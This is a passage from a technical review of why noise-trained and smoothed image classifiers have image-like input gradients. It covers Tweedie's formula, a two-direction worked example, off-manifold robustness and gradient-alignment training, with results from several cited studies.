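Ye and Farnia describe the difference between the averaged gradient and the plain one as a loss of fidelity. That loss matters to someone who wants to know why a particular network misclassified an image. It matters less for smoothed classifiers, because the averaged gradient is exactly the gradient of the smoothed classifier, and the base network is only a component.

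In return, averaging makes the gradients of separately trained networks more alike, which Ye and Farnia also tested with a measure that ignores the gradients' length. They took the 500 strongest pixels in each map and divided the number of pixels in both sets by the number in at least one. For two ResNet-50s, each trained on a different 500,000 ImageNet photographs, averaging over 100 noisy copies with σ = 0.15 doubled this overlap from 0.061 to 0.122. The number of shared pixels rose from about 57 to about 109, whereas two random sets of 500 pixels in a 224 by 224 image would share about five. A measure of structural similarity, which equals 1 for identical maps, rose from 0.163 to 0.227.

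Averaging also increased the overlap between networks of different designs, from 0.025 to 0.068 for a ResNet-50 and a Swin transformer, which processes an image in patches. But even after averaging, nearly four-fifths of the strongest pixels differed between the two ResNet-50s.

Peng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, measured how closely a classifier's gradients align with changes that keep an image realistic. They took these changes from an image generator, a network that turns k numbers into an image. Small changes to the k numbers move the image in a k-dimensional set of directions, and the alignment score is the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the nearest of these directions. A random vector scores about √(k/d), where d is the number of values in the image, or 0.1 if k = 100 and d = 10,000. The gradients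 of ordinary face classifiers scored only slightly better than random vectors, even late in a search, when the classifier had become confident of the target class. Peng and colleagues then averaged the gradients over slightly altered copies of the image, to cancel the components that varied from copy to copy, and obtained better images from the generator.

All these results come from moderate noise or small alterations. Under heavier noise, a clean-trained network can no longer recognise the images. The clean-trained face classifier of Vaeth and colleagues was reduced to guessing at a noise level that, with the usual scaling of pixels in diffusion models, corresponds to a σ of at most about 0.27. This is well below the 0.5 that Kaur and colleagues used, though on much smaller images. Vaeth and colleagues also measured how stable the gradients were. They took pairs of images with the same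 noise at two neighbouring strengths and divided the change in the gradient by the distance between the images. This ratio was much higher for the clean-trained classifier than for the noise-trained one, meaning its gradients were less stable. Giving the clean-trained classifier a denoised estimate of each image restored most of its accuracy, but its gradients remained less stable.

Averaging at such a noise level removes fluctuations from the gradient, but it cannot add features that the network fails to detect under noise.

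### What a network learns from noisy images

Training on noise changes the probabilities that the base network learns to estimate. The best possible network under cross-entropy loss outputs the true probability of each class given its input, which in noise training is a photograph with noise added.

Let p_σ(x|y) be the density of noisy images of class y. Adding noise turns each clean photograph into a Gaussian cloud of possible noisy ones, so this density is the density of clean images blurred by a Gaussian. Rearranging the formula behind classifier guidance then gives the ideal network's gradient:

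∇log p_σ(y|x) = ∇log p_σ(x|y) − ∇log p_σ(x)

For an ideal noise-trained classifier, the gradient of the log-probability of class y is the density score of the blurred data in class y minus the density score of the blurred data from all classes together.

A result known as Tweedie's formula shows what this difference looks like. If x₀ is the clean photograph behind a noisy image x, then

∇log p_σ(x) = (E[x₀ | x] − x)/σ²

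and the same holds within a class. Sahu, Banerjee and Wu (2026), in *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control*, use a version of this formula for the overall density. Subtracting it from the version for class y cancels x:

∇log p_σ(y|x) = (E[x₀ | x, y] − E[x₀ | x])/σ²

The first average is the best guess at the clean photograph given that it belongs to class y, and the second is the best guess without knowing the class. Both are averages of photographs, so the gradient is the difference between two pictures. If the noisy image could show either a terrier or a cat, the gradient for "terrier" adds the terrier's features and subtracts the cat's.

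This is a direct reason for noise training to produce image-like gradients, and it suggests why the noise level matters. With heavier noise, a wider range of clean photographs could have produced the same noisy image, and their average keeps only the broad features. Kaur and colleagues likewise found that their pictures changed from scattered details to whole objects as σ rose.

The first identity has a counterpart for an ideal clean-trained classifier, with clean densities in place of blurred ones, but that counterpart is much less useful. Photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, so training on clean images barely constrains how the network behaves between and beyond them, and the gradient depends on that behavior. Training on noisy images places examples all around each photograph, so the loss constrains the output in every direction.

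Cross-entropy determines only the differences between logits, so the argument does not fully determine the gradient of the expected logit, which Kaur and colleagues followed for most of their pictures.

### An example with two directions

A small calculation shows how training on noise can turn a gradient towards visible features when averaging over noise cannot. Suppose two classes, +1 and −1, are equally common, and images vary in two independent directions. Direction A is a visible feature, such as the outline of an object, with class means at +1 and −1 and a within-class variance of 1. Direction B is an invisible pattern, with class means at +0.01 and −0.01 and a within-class variance of 0.0001.

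The standard deviation along B is 0.01, so in both directions the class means lie one standard deviation from the midpoint. The two directions are therefore equally informative. Either one identifies the class 84% of the time, and both together do so 92% of the time.

For Gaussian classes with means ±m and variance v, the logarithm of the odds in favour of class +1 is

((x + m)² − (x − m)²)/(2v) = (2m/v) x

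An ideal classifier adds up such terms, one for each direction. On clean images, the weight is 2 × 1/1 = 2 for A and 2 × 0.01/0.0001 = 200 for B. The gradient is therefore (2, 200), which points almost entirely along B, the invisible pattern.

Noise with σ = 0.5 adds 0.25 to both variances. The weight for A falls to 2/1.25 = 1.6, and the weight for B to 0.02/0.2501, or about 0.08. The gradient now lies within three degrees of A, the visible feature.

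| Training images | Weight on A | Weight on B | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on noisy images | Distance from a class mean to the decision boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2 | 200 | 92% | 52% | 0.02 |
| Noisy, σ = 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.08 | 84% | 81% | 1.00 |

The noise-trained classifier is less accurate on clean images because it has almost stopped using B, but moving an average image across its boundary takes a change fifty times as large. The shift in weights that makes the classifier robust also makes its gradient visible.

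Averaging over noise does not improve the clean-trained classifier. Its logit is linear, so the gradient is (2, 200) at every noisy copy of the image, and the average gradient is the same. Probabilities and votes depend on the image only through 2x_A + 200x_B, so averaging them changes the gradient's length but not its direction. The certified radius for an image at a class mean is still 0.02.

Noise training suppresses B because the classes differ along it by far less than σ, not because B is invisible. A noise-trained network would still use the hidden static from the earlier half-space example, which puts the class means five standard deviations of the noise from the midpoint. The effect on real photographs depends on their statistics. They vary much more in broad patterns than in fine ones, so noise tends to mask the fine patterns first.

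### Where real networks depart from the example

Averaging over noise can change the gradients of real networks because they are not linear. Clean training images span only a narrow strip along B, and the network's slope may differ outside it. Suppose the network's output stops changing beyond three standard deviations from the class means, which is past ±4 along A and past ±0.04 along B. With σ = 0.5, only about 6% of the noisy copies of an image then land within ±0.04 along B, so the averaged weight on B falls from 200 to about 13, while the weight on A stays close to 2.

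In this version, averaging reduces the ratio of the B weight to the A weight from 100 to about 6, so the invisible pattern still dominates. Noise training reduces the ratio to 0.05. Averaging also helps by cancelling components that change sign from copy to copy, as the rapid fluctuations that Smilkov and colleagues observed would. Both effects fit their finding that averaging improves the maps of a clean-trained network but does not make them as clear as averaging and noise training do together.

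The example also oversimplifies the classes. With Gaussian classes of equal variance, the ideal gradient is the same at every image. In photographs, the features that distinguish a terrier depend on where the terrier is, so the gradient of even an ideal noise-trained classifier varies from image to image.

### How noise changes the training loss

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, connect noise training to density scores by another route. They hold the network's weights θ fixed and ask how its cross-entropy loss on noisy images changes as the noise grows. If s = σ² is the variance of the noise and L(s) is the average loss, their theorem is

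dL/ds = ½ E[∇log p_θ(y|x) · ∇log p_s(x|y)]

The first factor is the network's log-probability gradient for the correct class, and the second is the score of that class's noise-blurred density.

The proof uses the fact that Gaussian blurring spreads a density in the same way as heat spreads through a material, so that ∂p_s/∂s = ½∇²p_s, where ∇² is the sum of the second derivatives. Substituting this into the loss gives

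dL/ds = −½ E_y ∫ ∇²p_s(x|y) log p_θ(y|x) dx

Integration by parts moves one derivative onto the logarithm and removes the minus sign. Replacing ∇p_s with p_s∇log p_s then gives the theorem.

For small noise, L(s) is approximately L(0) plus s times this derivative at s = 0. Noise training thus resembles ordinary training with an extra term, which is lowest when the network's gradient points against the density score of the class. Pang and colleagues call this gradient alignment and describe it as further evidence that robust learning has generative properties.

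The sign makes that reading doubtful. The negative of the density score points towards less likely images of the class, but the gradient of an ideal classifier for noise of variance s points, on average, partly along the density score itself. If g_y is the ideal classifier's log-probability gradient for class y, the density score of that class is g_y + ∇log p_s(x). At any image, the average of g_y over the classes, weighted by their probabilities, is zero because the probabilities always sum to one. The expected dot product in the theorem therefore reduces to the mean of ‖g_y‖², which is never negative.

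The extra term is more naturally seen as a penalty on steep gradients. A second integration by parts turns the dot product into the average curvature of the loss. For two classes with a linear log-odds function w·x, this curvature is p(1 − p)‖w‖², where p is the probability of either class. In the two-direction example, ‖w‖² is 40,004 for the clean-trained classifier, and direction B accounts for 40,000 of it, so the penalty falls almost entirely on the invisible pattern. Smilkov and colleagues cite Bishop's similar 1995 result that training with noise acts like Tikhonov regularisation, a standard penalty that makes a fitted function smoother.

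The theorem holds for any weights, including random ones, so it describes the loss and not the gradient of a trained network. The small-noise approximation also breaks down at the noise levels of interest. In the example, noise with σ = 0.5 adds 2,500 times the original variance along B. Pang and colleagues do not present their explanation as conclusive, and the gradients they show come from an adversarially trained network.

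### Why averaging still helps after noise training

The account based on blurred data describes an ideal classifier. A real one only approximates the right probabilities, and the loss does not measure its gradients. Sahu and colleagues add fine ripples to an ideal classifier's output to show how wrong the gradients can be when the probabilities are nearly right. For example, adding 0.01 sin(1000x) to a logit changes it by at most 0.01, which barely affects the loss, but changes the gradient by up to 10. Halving the height of the ripple and quadrupling its frequency brings the loss even closer to its minimum and doubles the error in the gradient.

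Sahu and colleagues also prove a bound on the gradient error of classifiers that are as smooth as the true class probabilities. If the average KL divergence between the true and predicted probabilities, a measure of how much they differ, is ε², the mean squared error of the gradient is at most of order dε, ignoring logarithmic factors. In general, no better rate is possible. Reducing this bound tenfold requires a divergence a hundred times smaller, and because the bound grows with the dimension d, it is weak for large images. They therefore recommend choosing a guidance classifier for its smoothness as well as its accuracy.

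Averaging can supply some of that smoothness after training. Averaging over noise of σ = 0.01 is enough to remove the ripple in the example, and it barely affects features that change slowly. Noise training determines which features the network relies on, while averaging removes gradient errors that have too little effect on the training loss to be corrected during training. This would explain why combining the two gave the best maps in the four-way comparison.

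Noisy copies also help because a network trained at σ = 0.5 has seen only noisy photographs, so a clean photograph is unfamiliar input until noise is added. One noisy copy is enough for this. That may be part of why Kaur and colleagues could use a single copy per step and their pictures lost so little, along with the noise averaging out across steps.

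## How closely noise-trained gradients match a generative model

The gradient of an ideal noise-trained classifier equals the difference between two density scores, so a real classifier's gradient might resemble the score that a diffusion model estimates. Srinivas and colleagues measured this resemblance on CIFAR-10. As they increased the training noise, the resemblance rose to a peak and then fell along with the networks' accuracy. They use "randomized smoothing" to refer only to the training loss, and they did not average gradients over noisy copies of the input. Their results therefore concern noise training alone, whereas Kaur and colleagues had combined it with averaging.

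### How the comparison works

Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18s, smaller relatives of the ResNet-50, on noisy images, adversarially with PGD, or with a penalty on the gradient's length. A fourth group had a penalty on how much added noise changes the output. They varied the strength of each method, which for noise training means the noise level, and used ten random seeds for the main results. For each network and image, the comparison on CIFAR-10 has four steps:

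1. Compute the gradient of each class's logit with respect to the pixels, and add up the ten gradients.
2. Estimate the density score with a diffusion model's denoiser D, as (D(x, σ) − x)/σ² with σ = 0.5.
3. Treat the two results as pictures and compute their LPIPS distance. LPIPS feeds both pictures to AlexNet, an early image classifier, and measures how much its internal activations differ.
4. Subtract the distance from 1, so that a higher number means more similar pictures.

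The first step needs logits because the ten probabilities always sum to one, so their gradients would sum to zero. A second version of the comparison showed the same pattern using only the predicted class's logit and a diffusion model that takes the class as an input.

The diffusion models scale pixels to [−1, 1], so σ = 0.5 corresponds to σ = 0.25 for pixels scaled to [0, 1]. Srinivas and colleagues chose this noise level because the density score looked best there. They chose it before computing any LPIPS distances, so they could not have tuned it to get a better match.

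Srinivas and colleagues use the density score in place of the gradient of the best possible classifier, which nobody can compute. They justify this by arguing that both point along realistic changes to the image, but two realistic changes can be completely different. If grass is equally common behind cats and dogs, the best possible classifier's gradient doesn't change the grass, whereas the density score includes changes that would make the grass more realistic.

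Srinivas and colleagues measured the sum of the logits' gradients, but cross-entropy determines only the differences between logits, so it does not fix this sum. If the sum resembles a density score, the reason must lie partly in the network's architecture and in how training finds a solution, not only in the formula for the ideal classifier.

### The rise and fall of similarity

With noise training, adversarial training or the gradient penalty, the gradients' similarity to the density score rose gradually as the training became stronger, peaked at an intermediate strength, and then declined. Gradients near the peak also visibly resemble the density score, while those from either end of the range do not look like images.

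Srinivas and colleagues tested noise training only on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet and a version of it shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, they used adversarially trained networks. Similarity rose with robustness on both datasets. On the smaller images, they also trained excessively robust networks, and similarity fell again for those.

The decline seems to conflict with the results of Kaur and colleagues, whose ImageNet pictures kept improving up to σ = 1.00. Image size may explain the difference. Averaging each 7 by 7 block of a 224-pixel photograph gives a 32-pixel image, the size used in CIFAR-10, and divides σ by seven. Noise at σ = 1.00 on ImageNet therefore hides about as much as noise at σ = 0.14 on CIFAR-10, so Kaur and colleagues may not have reached the noise levels at which gradients get worse.

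Part of the decline may also come from how the match was measured. An ideal network's gradient is made of density scores blurred by the same amount of noise the network was trained on. Srinivas and colleagues compared every network with a density score at one fixed noise level, so networks trained on much heavier noise would match it less well even if their gradients still showed recognisable, broader shapes. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the match also peaked for adversarially trained networks, which were not trained on noise. Repeating the comparison with density scores at several noise levels would show whether the peak moves.

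### Sensitivity along and away from the data

Srinivas and colleagues attribute the pattern to the directions in which a network is robust. Realistic images occupy only a thin, curved surface, called the data manifold, in the space of all possible pixel values. The manifold's tangent space at an image contains the directions that run along the surface, such as a slight turn of a dog's head. Adding noise mostly moves the image away from the surface.

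To define off-manifold robustness, let u be Gaussian noise and u_off the part of it perpendicular to the tangent space. For one output f of the network, the ratio is

ρ = E[(f(x + u_off) − f(x))²] / E[(f(x + u) − f(x))²]

A small ρ means that off-manifold noise contributes little to the network's response. Their first theorem states that for very small noise, ρ is also the share of the gradient's squared length that lies off the manifold. To see this, write g for the gradient and s for the standard deviation of the noise. The output then changes by about g·u, whose mean square is s²‖g‖². With only the off-manifold noise, the mean square is s²‖g_off‖², where g_off is the part of g perpendicular to the tangent space. Dividing the two gives

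ρ = ‖g_off‖²/‖g‖²

A network whose output does not change when static is added to its input therefore has a gradient free of static. This holds for any differentiable function, so the theorem does not explain why training would produce such a network.

Measuring the two kinds of robustness requires an estimate of the tangent space. Srinivas and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers, 128 in this case, and reconstructs the image from them. Changing each number slightly shifts the reconstruction, which gives 128 directions in pixel space. They projected random noise onto the space spanned by these directions to get on-manifold changes, and used the perpendicular remainder for off-manifold changes. They then compared how far the two kinds of change, at equal length, moved the classifier's output.

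With little or no robust training, the networks reacted more strongly to off-manifold changes than to on-manifold ones. Stronger training steadily reduced the off-manifold response, while the on-manifold response at first stayed roughly constant. Eventually the on-manifold response fell as well, and accuracy dropped steeply with it. Srinivas and colleagues divide the range into three regimes:

| Regime | Off-manifold response | On-manifold response | Accuracy | Gradient |
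|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | large, but falling | roughly constant | high | not image-like |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | smaller than the on-manifold response | roughly constant | high | closest to the density score |
| Excessive robustness | small | falling | falls steeply | less and less like the density score |

"Bayes-aligned" refers to the Bayes-optimal classifier, the best possible given perfect knowledge of the data. Srinivas and colleagues suggest that robust training should aim to match this classifier's robustness and not exceed it.

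Despite the name of the middle regime, a network can be more robust off the manifold than on it while most of its gradient still lies off the manifold. Of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, 128 are on-manifold and 2,944 are off-manifold. If changes of equal length have equal effects on and off the manifold, about 96% of the gradient's squared length is off-manifold, the same as for a random vector. If off-manifold changes have half the effect of on-manifold ones, the share is still 85%. It drops to 50% only when they have about a fifth of the effect.

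### Why robust training would act mainly off the manifold

The methods for making these networks robust do not distinguish between on- and off-manifold directions. Gaussian noise, for example, is equally strong in every direction. Srinivas and colleagues argue that the difference comes from the classification loss. The penalty on the gradient's length splits into two parts:

loss + λ‖g‖² = loss + λ‖g_on‖² + λ‖g_off‖²

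Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training images lie on the manifold, and a network has to respond to on-manifold changes to tell the classes apart. Shrinking g_on therefore raises the classification loss, while shrinking g_off does not. A modest penalty should remove mainly the off-manifold part, and a large one should also shrink the on-manifold part and reduce accuracy. This matches the order in which the two responses fell.

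Linear models allow an exact version of the argument. Srinivas and colleagues give it for a penalty on the weights, and noise training has the same effect. If the model w·x predicts a number y with squared error, averaging over the noise gives

E[(w·(x + ε) − y)²] = (w·x − y)² + σ²‖w‖²

Any part of w perpendicular to all the training images has no effect on w·x but increases ‖w‖², so the best solution under noise sets it to zero. Without noise, the loss doesn't depend on this part, so gradient descent leaves it at its random starting value. Since the gradient of w·x with respect to x is w, this part appears in the gradient as a random pattern.

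Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous explanation for deep networks and that their evidence is empirical. Their argument also assumes that off-manifold directions carry no information about the class. An autoencoder that encodes each image in 128 numbers has to leave out fine detail, some of which may help to identify the class. In the earlier two-direction example, it would probably drop the faint pattern B. Off-manifold robustness would then require ignoring B, which lowers accuracy on clean images from 92% to 84%.

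For their second theorem, Srinivas and colleagues divide each image into a signal, the pixels that carry information about the class, and a distractor, the pixels that do not, such as the grass behind the cats and dogs. They prove that the gradient of a Bayes-optimal classifier is zero on the distractor, because the density scores for the different classes are equal there and their difference is zero. They hypothesise that gradients are perceptually aligned exactly when they lie on the signal part of the manifold.

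They tested this on handwritten digits with a letter "A" placed above or below each digit as a distractor. An ordinary network tolerated noise on the letter better than noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained network, whose gradients also looked image-like. They did not test a noise-trained network. They also point out that many data sets have no clean division between signal and distractor, because with enough varied classes even the background helps identify the class.

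### From noise-trained networks to smoothed classifiers

Srinivas and colleagues did not test whether averaging a network's gradients over noisy copies of the input brings them closer to the density score. In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2023) compared gradients with the tangent space of the data, which they estimated with variational autoencoders, a type of generative model. They used several data sets, including digits, CIFAR-10 and medical images. Maps from SmoothGrad, which does this averaging, lay closer to the tangent space than plain gradients did, and maps closer to it tended to look more meaningful. Averaging and noise training thus appear to move the gradient in the same direction, so a full smoothed classifier would likely match the density score at least as well as its base network does. Measuring this directly would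 require only the existing networks and some extra backward passes.

Classifier guidance provides other evidence on noise training. *GradCheck* (2024) compares the directions of a classifier's gradients at different steps of the diffusion process. Without noise training, these gradients were almost at right angles to each other for most of the process, as random vectors in a high-dimensional space would be. Guidance from a noise-trained classifier had an accuracy over 80 percentage points higher and an FID 100 points lower. *GradCheck* did not average the noise-trained classifier's gradients over noisy copies either, so noise training alone can make gradients consistent enough to guide diffusion.

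### Whether people would agree

Srinivas and colleagues used LPIPS to represent human perception instead of asking people to judge the gradients. In the benchmark behind LPIPS, people choose which of two distorted patches of a photograph looks more like the original. A measure that does well on this task may not do as well on pictures of gradients, which have unusual colours and no natural background.

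A high similarity score could also reflect smoothness more than content. Density scores contain little visual noise, so a gradient might match them better because it is less noisy. Blurring a vanilla network's gradient and comparing it with the density score would test this. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) cites a related finding by Wolff and colleagues that blurring an ordinary classifier's inputs reproduces part of the human-like behaviour credited to generative models.

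Experiments by Chang Ortega and colleagues suggest that a gradient could become more like a density score without becoming more human-like. They trained networks of one design at eleven settings, from pure classification through mixtures to pure modelling of the distribution of images. They then compared the networks with people on six benchmarks, one of which compares the regions a network relies on with the regions people clicked on as useful for recognising an object. On every benchmark, a mixture matched people most closely. They did not test noise-trained or smoothed networks, and their generative networks are not diffusion models.

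The evidence from people is more direct for adversarial training. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* uses synthetic images that produce nearly the same activations in a network as a natural image does. People recognised these images more often when they came from adversarially trained networks. In earlier work on noise training, Jaini and colleagues found that training on diffusion-like noise increases a classifier's shape bias but lowers its accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of images. Shape bias is the tendency to classify an image by an object's shape when its texture belongs to something else, which people do about 96% of the time. It describes a network's answers, though, not what its gradient looks like.

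### Training the gradient directly

Ganz and colleagues tested the converse, whether giving a network aligned gradients makes it robust. They trained on unaltered images only and added a term to the loss that compares the network's gradients with target gradients:

cross-entropy + λ · Σ_y (1 − cos(∇f_y(x), g(x, y)))

Here f_y is the network's output for class y, g(x, y) is the target gradient for that class, and λ is the weight of the added term. The cosine depends only on direction, so this term does not reward short gradients.

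Ganz and colleagues used four target gradients. Three point from the image x to an image r of class y, so that g = r − x. In these, r is an arbitrary training image from the class, the class average, or the image in the class most similar to x. The fourth target is the density score for class y minus the overall density score, both from a diffusion model. This difference is the gradient of an ideal noise-trained classifier. They used medium noise levels because the two scores are almost identical under light noise, and under heavy noise their difference has little to do with the image.

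The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, without an attack and under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. The ℓ∞ attack can change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Training | No attack | ℓ2 attack, radius 0.5 | ℓ∞ attack, 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Target: arbitrary image | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| Target: class average | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
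| Target: most similar image | 80.7% | 42.1% | 7.5% |
| Target: difference of density scores | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

All four targets made the network far more robust, and the difference of density scores worked best. Increasing λ made the pictures more recognisable and the network more robust. When Ganz and colleagues doubled the radius of the ℓ2 attack to 1.0, the network trained on density scores was 30.4% accurate, compared with 18.8% for the network adversarially trained at radius 0.5. With a vision transformer instead of a ResNet-18, the density-score method was also more accurate than ℓ2 adversarial training, both when the images were not attacked (85.8% against 72.8%) and under an attack of radius 0.5 (61.0% against 43.0%).

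A two-dimensional experiment by Ganz and colleagues shows how this could work. They placed six clusters of points along a straight line, alternating between two classes. An ordinary network classified every test point correctly, but its decision boundary ran very close to the line, and an attack that moved points off the line reduced its accuracy to zero. They trained a second network so that its gradients pointed towards the nearest example of the other class, and therefore along the line. Its boundary was much further from the points, and it was still 75.5% accurate under the same attack. Srinivas and colleagues would call this off-manifold robustness.

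These results leave open whether robustness comes from the gradient's resemblance to a picture. Training gradients to point from the input x towards one arbitrary image r per class is crude, yet it accounts for most of the gain in ℓ2 robustness. The vector r − x is the gradient of −½‖x − r‖², so this target encourages each output to behave like a measure of closeness to r. Such a function changes gradually from image to image, which may be enough to make a network more robust. Replacing each r with a fixed pattern of static would help test this, because it would keep the gradual change but remove the recognisable content.

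### Noise-trained classifiers as teachers

Even if a noise-trained classifier's gradient resembles a density score, the classifier may learn different internal features from those of a diffusion model. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) compares the two as teachers for a network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10. An added loss term pulls the network's internal features towards those of the teacher, which has fixed weights and receives a noisy copy of the same image.

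Using a diffusion model as the teacher raised accuracy under the 8-level ℓ∞ attack from 63.35%, the figure without a teacher, to 64.09%. Huang and colleagues then replaced the diffusion model with a classifier that had the same encoder architecture and had trained on images with the same noise. Accuracy fell to 62.62%, lower than without a teacher. The noise-trained teacher was about as accurate as a simple classifier built on the diffusion model's features, so weaker recognition does not explain the result. They concluded that training on noisy inputs is not enough and that the diffusion model's generative training matters.

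They also found that the diffusion teacher made the student network's input gradients smaller overall, especially for broad patterns, while the noise-trained teacher made the student more sensitive to medium and fine detail. This is surprising if training on noise teaches a network to ignore fine detail, but the noise may have been too weak to do that. Its standard deviation was 0.1 on the diffusion model's scale, or about 0.05 with pixels scaled to [0,1]. The diffusion teacher helped at every noise level they tried from 0.05 to 0.5 on its own scale, but they report results for the noise-trained teacher only at 0.1.

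The experiment transferred internal features and did not compare either teacher's gradients with a density score, so it does not contradict the measurements of Srinivas and colleagues. The difference between the teachers is to be expected from their training. A classifier can discard everything the classes have in common, even when trained on noisy images, whereas a diffusion model needs that information to reconstruct the whole image.
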